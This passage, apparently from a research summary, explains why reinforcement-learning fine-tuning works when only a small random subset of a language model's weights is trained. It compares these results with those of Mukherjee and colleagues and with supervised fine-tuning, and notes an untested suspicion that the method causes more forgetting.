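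Their explanation is that each step of reinforcement learning may change the model's behaviour only slightly, so only a few directions in the space of weights matter. For the smaller model on the sorting task, they estimate about 44 such directions. If each direction is spread thinly over all the weights, almost any large random subset of them can produce the required changes, because the problem is like solving 44 equations with 4.9 million unknowns.

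This explains why the choice of weights hardly matters, but not why performance drops where it does. At 0.01%, the smaller model still has about 49,000 trainable weights, more than a thousand times the estimated number of directions.

The results are compatible with those of Mukherjee and colleagues. Full training can consistently change some weights rather than others, for reasons such as their size, even though the others would work equally well. The overlap between runs is therefore not evidence that the changed weights are necessary.

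This redundancy also appears in supervised fine-tuning. Adewuyi and colleagues cite earlier work in which training a random 0.001% of the weights was enough for language tasks. They also cite a study of image classifiers in which random masks did worse than those found by iterative pruning. A frozen pretrained model already has most of the abilities it needs, whereas a pruned network trained from its initial values has to learn them with the remaining connections.

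Adewuyi and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that random subsets make a model forget more of its earlier abilities, because full reinforcement learning tends to avoid the directions that matter most to those abilities. Their largest model was also far smaller than the biggest ones that Mukherjee and colleagues examined.
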